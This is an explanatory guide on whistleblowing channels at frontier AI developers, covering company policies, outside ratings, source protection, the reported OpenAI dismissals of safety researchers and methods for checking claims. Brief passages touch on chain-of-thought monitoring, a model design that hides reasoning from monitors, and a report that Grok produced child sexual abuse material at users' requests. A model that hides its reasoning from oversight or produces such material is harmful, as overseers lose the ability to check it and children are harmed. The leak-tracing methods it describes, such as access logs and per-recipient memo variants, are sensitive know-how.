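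The choice of category could matter a lot to the engineer from the earlier example, who reports that the developer skipped a promised safety test. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its published safety framework, as an AI safety concern, but it classes an intentional violation of its AI safety policies, or any violation of law, as misconduct. The engineer probably can't tell whether the test was skipped on purpose. But a large developer that ignores its own framework breaks California law, so the engineer would do well to describe the skipped test as a possible legal violation and ask Compliance to confirm which procedure it is following.

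A small outside channel could reasonably promise a reply from a person within two working days, a decision on whether to take the case within two weeks, and an update every month, even if nothing has happened.

### When a case goes to the board or outside

OpenAI leaves escalation to judgement. Compliance may take a safety concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee about serious misconduct. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, so taking a concern there doesn't bypass management. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove this override power. After a misconduct investigation, the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome.

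Fixed triggers for escalating a case are harder to evade. A case could go to a director automatically if it names an executive, if the person handling it misses a deadline, or if the source complains of retaliation. The source should also be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. Neither version of OpenAI's policy offers an appeal.

OpenAI's staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. The company's 2026 policy points them to the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues as well as for violations of law. An outside channel should normally get the source's consent before passing anything to a regulator or reporter. If it makes exceptions, such as for an imminent danger to life, it should explain them before the source says anything that might trigger one.

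| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Violations of law or company policy; other concerns go to the team responsible for the decision | Misconduct, plus any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; a separate, unpublished policy covers other wrongdoing |
| Recipients | Manager, HR, Legal, hotline | The same, plus Compliance and security investigators; Compliance or hotline for escalated safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer (December 2025 version) |
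| Anonymity | Hotline; ban on seeking out the source's identity | Two-way hotline; OpenAI says it can't access identifying metadata | Two-way anonymous reporting |
| Investigation | "Fair, accurate, and timely", with no deadlines | Deadlines for misconduct; informal review for safety concerns | No deadline for acknowledgement or feedback, by the Future of Life Institute's assessment |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated | None, by the same assessment |

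Anthropic updated its policy in February 2026 and told the Future of Life Institute that the update adds reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is useful because an employee who isn't sure a rule applies may not want to open a case against colleagues.

### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scored nine developers from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items, drawn mainly from the EU Whistleblower Directive and two sets of international guidelines. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7, xAI 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. The institute gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a low score may reflect either secrecy or a bad policy.

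The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. The average weights five groups of items equally, so full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

OpenAI's score on another item is probably too high. The institute gave the company full marks for having a separate channel for reports about executives, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the lack of a separate process for senior leadership among the policy's gaps. AIWI's reading fits the text better. OpenAI says it may inform the board's committees, but doesn't list them among the places where an employee can take a report.

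Some scores also depend on what the companies say about themselves. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked whether their policies protect employees who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the answer that promised full protection. But OpenAI's note on its answer mentions only government agencies, and its 2026 policy discusses protection for going to the media only in an appendix for the EU. Outsiders can't check Google's answer because its detailed internal policies aren't public, yet Google received 10 for protecting public disclosure in the 2026 ratings, against 5 for OpenAI and 0 for Anthropic. xAI claimed less. It reported that its unpublished policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations, and that it allows anonymous reports but doesn't specify technical measures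 to protect them.

AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the 2024 policy, and judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. It called the new version the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy at any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the criticisms arrived, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI. The policy still has gaps. For example, OpenAI doesn't commit to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, and only the EU appendix requires a source's consent before the company shares their identity more widely. But OpenAI lets all its personnel use the anonymous line, which is more than SB 53 requires.

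Nobody outside these companies can tell whether the channels work. All nine developers scored 0 for measuring effectiveness, which would include tracking outcomes, retaliation and how satisfied sources were. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy and to internal and external reviews, but that doesn't include publishing the results. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants developers to publish statistics on how many people use their channels and what happens to the reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Some large companies in other industries already publish these statistics.

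A company with a decent written policy can also be hostile to its critics. Meta scores close to the leaders, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. Under an arbitrator's emergency ruling, she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

### Whether employees trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and found that a large share didn't know about their company's internal channel or didn't understand it. One former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken the training on the channel. *AI Companies*, a page from AIWI's campaign for published policies, quotes an anonymous survey of insiders. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect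 consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

AIWI doesn't give the survey's sample size there, or any percentages or breakdown by company. The two quotations show that such fears exist but can't show how common they are, and people who distrust their employer may be more likely to answer a survey from a whistleblower group. One AI company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

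To show that internal reporting is risky, AIWI cites two figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme. About 75 per cent of successful sources had first reported internally, and 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. These figures describe different groups, so they don't give the odds of retaliation for an employee who uses the hotline. Part of the difference is also nearly inevitable, because an employer can't retaliate for a disclosure it doesn't know about. Still, AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern internally seems sensible, because a consultation costs little compared with losing a job.

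### What 30 known whistleblowers did

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied how whistleblowers in many industries behaved. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020.

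Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually reported to someone outside it. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent had their careers damaged. The ranges reflect cases where the answer was unclear. At least 87 per cent seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third had a grudge. Only four people sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. In 80 per cent of cases the wrongdoing was still going on.

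For anyone taking in reports, the most useful result is probably that sources move from reporting inside to reporting outside. An outside channel should assume that the source may have already complained internally, and ask whom they told, when and in what words. From the answers, the channel can tell what the developer already knew and whether it could easily guess who made a new report. The figure for grudges also matters, because a resentful source can be right.

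The sample can't show how often whistleblowing succeeds, because Beri and Baker included only successful disclosures. It also lacks people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, so it is hard to say what persuades someone to come forward. It is a poor guide to anonymity, since a source who stayed anonymous and had no trouble is unlikely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers. Retaliation may be overrepresented, because a dismissal helps make a case famous. Even without these biases, a sample of 30 would leave the retaliation rate uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

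Beri and Baker acknowledge most of these limits, and note that other studies also found that whistleblowers tend to have moral motives and to move towards outside recipients. The study is good evidence about what sources may go through, but its percentages are not a sound basis for telling an engineer the odds.

### Advice before a disclosure

Some people need an answer to a technical question before they know whether they have anything to report. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for this. The insider and AIWI choose independent experts together, and the insider asks them the question anonymously through a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. The engineer with the missing test might ask whether a similar evaluation could reasonably replace the promised one, without naming the developer, the model or the test.

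An expert who sees only the question can't know what the insider left out. If an engineer doesn't mention that another team ran a similar test a week earlier, the answer may be alarming and wrong. An answer from Third Opinion can help someone decide whether to make a disclosure, but an investigator shouldn't count it as corroboration.

Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the tech industry, lets insiders deposit a report in an encrypted digital safe. Psst can then look for other people with similar concerns, so that the first depositor doesn't have to act alone. This could help a lot at a developer where several people each know part of what happened. But if two depositors heard about the missing test from the same colleague, their matching reports still give the investigator only one source for it.

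Sources may also need a lawyer, and money to live on if they lose their job. AIWI runs a Contact Hub that connects insiders with specialist nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and it offers financial support through its Defense Grants. Anyone opening a new channel should arrange such referrals before taking the first report, because a source may need legal advice before they can safely say more.

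### Triage

Triage is the first sorting of reports, before investigation begins. It should produce a short record that another investigator could work from without having spoken to the source.

The first job is to split the report into single statements and mark each as something the source saw, heard or inferred. The engineer's report might look like this:

| Statement | Basis | Next question |
|---|---|---|
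| The cluster's job list showed no run of the promised test before release | Saw | Which dates did the list cover, and would a run on another cluster appear in it? |
| A manager told the evaluation team to skip the test | Heard from a colleague | Did the colleague see the instruction, or hear about it too? |
| Executives hid the omission from the board | Inferred, because nobody mentioned it at a staff meeting | Does the source know what the board received? |

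The engineer may be equally sure of all three statements, but only the first comes from direct observation, and even that doesn't prove the test never ran. The third isn't yet worth putting to the developer as an allegation. Splitting the report also stops a weak statement from discrediting a strong one, since the test may still be missing even if the board turns out to have known everything.

Next, the investigator rates severity and urgency separately. Severity is the harm that would follow if the report were true, and urgency is how soon the harm, or the loss of evidence, could happen. Neither rating should depend on how credible the source seems, because at this stage the investigator is deciding what to check first. A scale of low, medium and high is enough, with a sentence of reasons for each rating. A report that the developer skipped a cyberattack test on a model it will release on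 Friday would rate high on both. The same omission on a model since withdrawn might be an equally severe breach of the developer's promise, but it would be less urgent unless somebody was about to delete the logs.

The investigator should therefore list the records that may soon disappear, and note for each one where it is, who controls it and when it is likely to go. At an AI developer, the list might include:

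- chat messages that delete themselves after a set period
- job logs and evaluation outputs on temporary storage
- intermediate checkpoints, the saved copies of a model during training, which a developer may delete to save space
- the public page on which the developer made its promise
- the source's own access, if they are about to resign or change teams

An investigator can and should save the public page immediately. The other records are harder to secure without subpoena power. A request to keep one particular log may reveal what the source knows, so a request covering all evaluation records for the release is safer. If the source offers to copy the files, intake staff shouldn't encourage it before the source has seen a lawyer. In the meantime, the source can write down from memory what each record contained and when they saw it.

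Finally, the investigator decides whether to take the case, refer it elsewhere or close it, and explains the decision to the source. If the channel becomes well known, the investigator may have to do this very often. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, according to Beri and Baker, and critics of its programme say only 30 to 50 people sift them, which is 500 or more tips per person each year.

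### Polished reports drafted with AI

Language models make it harder to sort reports. A source can give a chatbot a few lines of notes and get back a fluent report with headings, a timeline and references to the relevant statutes. A detailed, orderly report used to be some evidence that the author had put in effort and knew the subject, but now it may show only that the author has access to a good model.

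This can make an honest source's report misleading. The engineer writes "I don't think they ran the test", and the model rewrites it as "The company failed to conduct the required evaluation". The engineer may not notice that their inference is now stated as fact, because the new sentence is close to what they believe. A model may also add a plausible date or job title that the engineer never gave. If the developer later shows that one such detail is false, it can use the error to attack the whole report.

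Rejecting reports because they seem AI-written would be a mistake. Some sources write in a second language, and others may use a model to disguise their writing style, which could help protect them. Software that claims to detect AI writing doesn't help much, since even a correct result doesn't show whether the developer ran the test at issue.

Investigators should routinely ask every source whether they used a model and whether they still have their original notes, which are usually more valuable than the finished report. If there are no notes, the investigator can go through the report one statement at a time and ask how the source knows it. A source who was there can often add details the report left out, such as what was on the screen or why they were looking at the job list that day. If an answer is vague, the investigator should move that statement from "saw" to "inferred" until something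 else supports it, though a vague answer doesn't prove that the source is lying.

The channel's website should also warn people, before they start writing, about using chatbots to draft a report. An employee who drafts a disclosure on a work account, or with a model their employer runs, may have given the employer a copy before the channel receives one.

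## Protecting the source from identification and retaliation

A developer can often identify an anonymous source without breaking any encryption, because its own systems record who knew what and when. Workplaces now document far more of what people do, as Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) points out, although many organisations assume that they will never find the person behind a leak.

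### How a company narrows the field

A company trying to identify a source would naturally start with its access logs, which list the accounts that opened or downloaded a file. Someone who opened the file outside their normal work the day before a disclosure will stand out. Even without logs, the company can narrow its search if the document had a small distribution list, such as a memo sent to nine people.

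Wording can also identify a source. People tend to repeat themselves, so a source who has already complained internally may use the same phrases with an investigator. A company can send each recipient a slightly different version of a memo, so that any quotation can be traced to one copy.

Companies can also inspect devices. They usually control work laptops and phones. They need an employee's cooperation to inspect a personal phone, but the employee may fear losing their job if they refuse. Even if the messages are gone, a phone can show that its owner used an encrypted app to talk to a particular person.

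OpenAI has reportedly automated part of its search for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives the text of a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, emails and Slack messages. The model then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. The report relies on one person familiar with the system, and it's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Such a tool would still weaken the common precaution of paraphrasing a document, because a language model can match the meaning even when the new wording defeats a keyword search.

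Details that seem harmless on their own can identify someone when a company combines them. Suppose an investigator writes to a developer about a skipped safety test. The letter quotes a planning document, describes a manager's remark at a meeting, and mentions that the source learned of the omission when they returned from leave in early May.

| Detail in the letter | Whom it fits | Candidates left |
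|---|---|---|
| Quotation from the planning document | 200 people in the access log | 200 |
| Remark at the meeting | 12 attendees, 7 of whom had opened the document | 7 |
| Return from leave in early May | 3 of the attendees, 2 of whom had opened the document | 2 |

Suppose a report alleging that a developer skipped a test mentions a meeting the source attended and the date the source went on leave, and only two employees fit both details. If one of them had argued for skipping the test, the developer would probably conclude that the other was the source. The leave date adds nothing to the allegation, and omitting it would leave seven candidates. Omitting the meeting as well would leave 200.

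This calculation assumes that the source belongs to all three groups. If an attendee described the meeting to a colleague who then went to the investigator, the developer would be choosing between two people, neither of whom was the source. Carelessly disclosed details can therefore hurt people who never spoke to an investigator.

### What an investigator may ask, store and repeat

An investigator needs to know how the source learned each fact, but may not need the source's name. It's more useful to ask who else knows these facts, whom the source has told, and which files the source has opened recently. The source should also say which details would identify them, because an outsider can't know, for example, that only three people were on leave. The investigator should not ask the source to go back for another document, because that would create a new log entry and possibly a new legal problem.

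A channel should keep anything that identifies the source in a separate file that as few people as possible can open, and use a code for the source in the case file. The code must not be a description, such as "the engineer back from leave". OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofits about their contacts with former employees, so a channel should assume that a developer's lawyers may read its notes. The channel can reduce the damage by recording less and by deleting identifying material on a schedule that it sets before taking any cases. It can't safely start deleting once it expects a lawsuit or a subpoena, because destroying evidence then may be a crime.

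Before repeating a detail to anyone, the investigator should count how many people fit both that detail and everything else already public or in letters to the developer. A reasonable rule would be not to repeat the detail if fewer than 20 people fit the combination, unless the source has approved the exact wording. The threshold is arbitrary, but applying one requires somebody to do the count.

Sometimes these precautions aren't enough to hide the source's identity. If only four people knew that the test hadn't run, the allegation itself narrows the possible sources to those four, however carefully the investigator writes the letter. The source should know this before deciding whether to go ahead.

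### The OpenAI dismissals of autumn 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. According to their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Before joining OpenAI, the three had helped write a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers to see how it reached a decision.

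The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, also published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

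METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the Hugging Face logs, so Korbak had his own reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. Korbak says he used both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which are deleted automatically after a chosen time.

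About a week later, around 1 October, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, places the dismissals two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed developers to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch, who runs the whistleblower nonprofit AIWI, considers the timing damning.

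OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It did not say what the information was. On 9 October, after the researchers had published their letter, the company said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ reported that the company also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

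The three dismissed researchers deny leaking to The Information, sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, or dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. Greenblatt also denies being the source of any leak to The Information. OpenAI seems to have given the researchers different reasons for dismissing them. Korbak says he was told, only verbally, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni says he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He calls the dismissals pretextual.

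Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. Financial Express reported that she then opened a sensitive email by mistake, because her phone mixed the executive's inbox with her own, and told the executive immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

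OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rules that the researchers broke. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. They don't seem to have published the authorisation that Balesni describes, Wang's requests to remove her access, or the Signal chats, some of which may no longer exist. An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI punished three people for working with safety organisations, dismissed them for serious breaches that it prefers not to describe, or did some of each.

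On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the three people OpenAI had fired, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Citing The New York Times, they added that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned those warnings.

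The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered publicly, and the signatories couldn't compel it to because they were in the minority. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that this may change on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and gain subpoena power.

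### Why the motive is hard to prove

In many retaliation cases, the employer cites misconduct unrelated to the disclosure. In February 2026, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. That dispute may be hard to resolve, but an investigator could at least ask the colleague and any witnesses what happened, without having to judge the argument about erotica.

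Korbak's case is harder to classify. Suppose he sent Greenblatt a message on Signal about the Hugging Face logs. OpenAI could say he used an unapproved app to talk to a suspected leaker, Korbak could say he was doing his job with METR's contractor, and both might be right. If the message has disappeared, neither can show whether it contained a secret.

OpenAI's managers may also have had mixed motives. They might sincerely have lost trust in Balesni because he spoke to outsiders so often, and also been annoyed by what he was asking for. Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he spoke "too much" to safety organisations, which is consistent with either a worry about secrets or hostility to outside scrutiny.

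California's SB 53 probably gives the researchers little protection for contacting an outside evaluator, since evaluators aren't among the recipients it lists. Their internal complaints may be a better basis for a claim. The three say they had raised concerns inside the company about designs that would be harder to understand or control, and Korbak says he objected that METR wouldn't get enough access. They would have to show that SB 53 covers their roles and the dangers they reported, and that their complaints contributed to the dismissals.

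The timing is only weak evidence, because the dismissals closely followed both the safety proposals and the leak. OpenAI's treatment of other staff who broke the same rules would be more useful evidence. Korbak says that disappearing messages are considered a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. His case would look stronger if OpenAI had tolerated them among staff who never dealt with evaluators, and weaker if it had dismissed other people for similar conduct. An investigator would also want to know who made the decision, what they had read, and whether they had written down their reasons beforehand, but OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence.

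### What written rules could settle in advance

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. A page of rules agreed before METR arrived could have covered:

- who may speak to the evaluator, and whether anyone else needs permission first
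- which subjects are off limits, with examples
- which apps staff may use, and how long they must keep messages
- who can approve sharing a document, and where they record the approval
- how to report an accidental disclosure, and what will happen to someone who does so promptly

These rules would let an investigator check Korbak's use of Signal against their wording and Balesni's authorisation against a record. The rules wouldn't reveal who had spoken to The Information, and they barely apply to an executive's inbox.

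Anthropic has written a rule about what its employees can share with METR. When it announced in October that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" to its systems, it told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as "model architectures" that it considered likely to leak. Employees therefore know about the exception, even if they disagree with it.

In November, OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, published its terms, which Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes. Under these terms, if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list,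 and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Under the rule, someone in Korbak's position would have known much more clearly what he was allowed to do. But the rule also makes the assessors unsuitable as a confidential channel. If an employee outside the list approaches them with a serious concern, OpenAI is likely to learn who the employee is before the employee and the assessors can discuss it. A developer that wants both control over its secrets and honest reports from staff could exempt safety concerns from the requirement. The assessors could then hear the concern, keep the employee's name confidential, and ask OpenAI for the relevant records as part of a wider request.

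### Leaks and disclosures

Developers have secrets worth protecting. A rival that learned how OpenAI built Astra might save months of work, and an attacker could exploit a detailed account of the gaps in a company's monitoring. A developer that never investigated leaks would struggle to keep either kind of information private and would have less reason to give outside evaluators access.

One document can contain both a secret and a warning. The worry about Astra concerned its design, so a source could hardly raise it without mentioning the design, but they could leave out a great deal. Readers could understand the disclosure "The new model writes down less of its reasoning, and managers knew that monitoring would suffer" without seeing the equations. Balesni says he similarly removed company secrets from his proposal before sending it to Greenblatt.

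For each submission, a channel can ask how little technical detail someone would need to check the allegation. Material that shows danger or wrongdoing is a disclosure, even when the source has a grudge. The channel should decline material that shows only how a product works, and it should refuse passwords and model weights, whatever else comes with them. When a submission contains both an allegation and trade secrets, one technically skilled reviewer can separate them so that the rest of the team sees only what it needs. The channel should publish this policy, because a developer that knows the channel turns away trade secrets has less reason to look for the people who use it.

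Developers could limit their own leak investigations. If an investigation uncovers an employee's contact with a lawyer, a regulator or a whistleblower channel, the security team could stop and hand the matter to someone outside management. That person could check whether a real secret had left the company without revealing to executives who had complained. OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify anonymous users of its hotline, but a rule limited to the hotline wouldn't protect someone who had gone to a lawyer or regulator instead.

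### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

A developer can also discourage sources before they have said anything. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's increasing military work. She said her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures, and that he had formally complained about it in September without result.

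Current staff in the UK then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November Google said it had removed the post-employment part of the clause for new hires. It also said staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels.

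The clause resembles OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, but these employees accepted it while still employed. Google hasn't said whether it will amend existing contracts. Its promise not to enforce the clause is useful, but an amended contract would be harder for a later executive to reverse.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any contract term void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a specified failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. An engineer who reports a dangerous model may well qualify, but one who reports a lawful military contract because they think it is immoral may not. Most employees can't easily tell which disclosures are protected, and one said that if such a term isn't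 enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". An investigator can help by asking sources for their contracts early and sending them to a lawyer who can say which terms would be enforceable.

### Outcomes in AIWI's database

AIWI has published 22 cases of people who raised concerns at AI and technology companies, 6 with named sources and 16 with anonymous ones. It chose them from more than 70, using public information, and didn't ask the companies for their side. The six named cases turned out very differently for the people involved:

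| Source | What happened |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, with the Right to Warn signatories | He resigned and risked about $2 million in equity, which he kept |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | She disclosed internal documents and testified about them |
| Jack Poulson, Google | He resigned after about a month of seeking answers internally |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | The company pushed her out after executives blocked a research publication |
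| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | He faced surveillance and sanctions, won two legal cases and about £10,000, and remains unemployed |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | He still works there |

AIWI adds that three of the six have founded organisations working on AI accountability. It found evidence of legal support in half the cases and thinks the true figure is probably higher. Krupski's case shows that a source can win in court and still be worse off. But six well-known people can't show what usually happens, and neither could Beri and Baker's 30.

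The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all reached the public through journalists. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. AIWI's summaries describe what the sources revealed but include very little about what happened to them afterwards, including whether any employer identified them. This gap is partly unavoidable, because following up an anonymous source in public could expose them, but it means the database can't show whether anonymity protects sources. AIWI cites one of the 16 cases, the report about OpenAI's leak-hunting version of ChatGPT, as a reason not to regard anonymity as permanent.

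More than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. An account like that would be harder for a company to trace to one employee than a detail only one person could have known.

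## Establishing facts from outside the developer

Even if a source is protected, an investigator still has to establish whether the disclosure is true. If the developer won't help, the investigator has to work out what evidence the alleged events would have left in places the developer doesn't control, and then look there.

### Claims that could turn out false

The claim "The company ignored its safety policy" is too vague to test, because almost any reply from the company would be consistent with it. A better claim is "Nobody ran the promised test on this model before its release on 20 May", which one dated record of a run would refute.

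Before searching, the investigator should write down what an outsider could expect to find if each claim is true, and what else could explain the same traces. Almost any oddity seems to fit an allegation once somebody has found it, so the list has to come first. For the engineer who reported a skipped safety test, it might look like this:

| Claim | What would refute it | Traces outside the developer if true | Rival explanation |
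|---|---|---|---|
| The published policy promised the test for this model | The policy's wording on the release date | Archived copies of the policy | The policy exempted minor updates, and this was one |
| Nobody ran the test before release | A dated record of a run | No result in the safety report published with the model | A contractor ran the test and the developer didn't publish the result |
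| A manager told the team to skip it | A message from the manager asking for the test | Former staff or contractors who saw the instruction | A fault delayed the test and nobody rescheduled it |
| Executives knew before release | A briefing that told them the test had run | Careful public statements that list other tests but not this one | The manager misled them |

A result missing from a safety report is weak evidence, since developers leave results out for many reasons. If one explanation is that a contractor did the work, the investigator can test this by asking the few outside firms that do such work.

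It makes sense to check first whether the developer promised the test in its policy. That may take an hour with an archived web page, and if there was no such promise, the rest of the case changes completely.

### How much a second witness adds

Former employees, contractors and staff at partner organisations may know about the events the source reported. The investigator should ask each of them how they know, because a second witness adds much to the evidence only if they learned the fact separately from the first. The investigator shouldn't read them the source's account, because people easily adopt details they have just heard.

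Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the test never ran, which is odds of 1 to 4. A witness then says that it never ran. The investigator thinks 40 per cent of people in that witness's position would say so if it were true, and 10 per cent would if it were false. The witness's account is therefore four times as likely if the test never ran, so the investigator multiplies the odds by four.

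| Evidence so far | Multiply the odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One witness | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| A second, independent witness of equal weight | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Instead, a second witness who mostly heard it from the first | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 | about 55% |

The colleague who heard the story over lunch would probably repeat it whether or not the test ran, so their account barely changes the odds. The investigator should not multiply the odds by 1.2 again for each further colleague who heard it. Eight of them would then count for slightly more than one independent witness (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3), even though all eight would be wrong if the story was wrong. Witnesses who have never spoken to each other can also share an error, for instance if they looked at the same results page and it had failed to load one of the tests.

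These factors are judgements, and nobody can measure them. With a factor of two for each witness, two independent witnesses would raise the claim's probability to only 50 per cent. An investigator who published "80 per cent" on this basis would claim far too much precision, but writing the factors down forces colleagues to say where they disagree.

Press reports often give the number of witnesses without saying how many saw the events themselves. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which summarises the anonymous cases in its database, describes a 2025 press report that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the company's testing, one of whom had tested its o3 model. METR also corroborated it. Its account is probably worth more than one more anonymous source's, because METR would have known from its own work how much time OpenAI allowed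 for testing.

### Documents, public statements and filings

A document can be stronger evidence than several witnesses if the company confirms it is real. One anonymous Meta employee was the source for a 2025 Reuters story about a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". According to AIWI, Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it.

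The Meta policy could show what the company permitted, but not how often its chatbots behaved that way. Other documents turn out to be unadopted drafts or single messages from long exchanges. Determining whether a file is authentic is a separate task that requires technical checks.

Public statements are easier to get, and comparing them over time can produce good questions. If a developer's policy promised a test "before every release" in January and "where appropriate" in June, the developer weakened the promise. The change doesn't show that anyone broke the promise before June, and companies also revise policies for routine reasons. Contradictions about facts are more useful. If an executive told a conference in April that the test was complete, and the developer's report in June described it as still planned, at least one of the statements was wrong.

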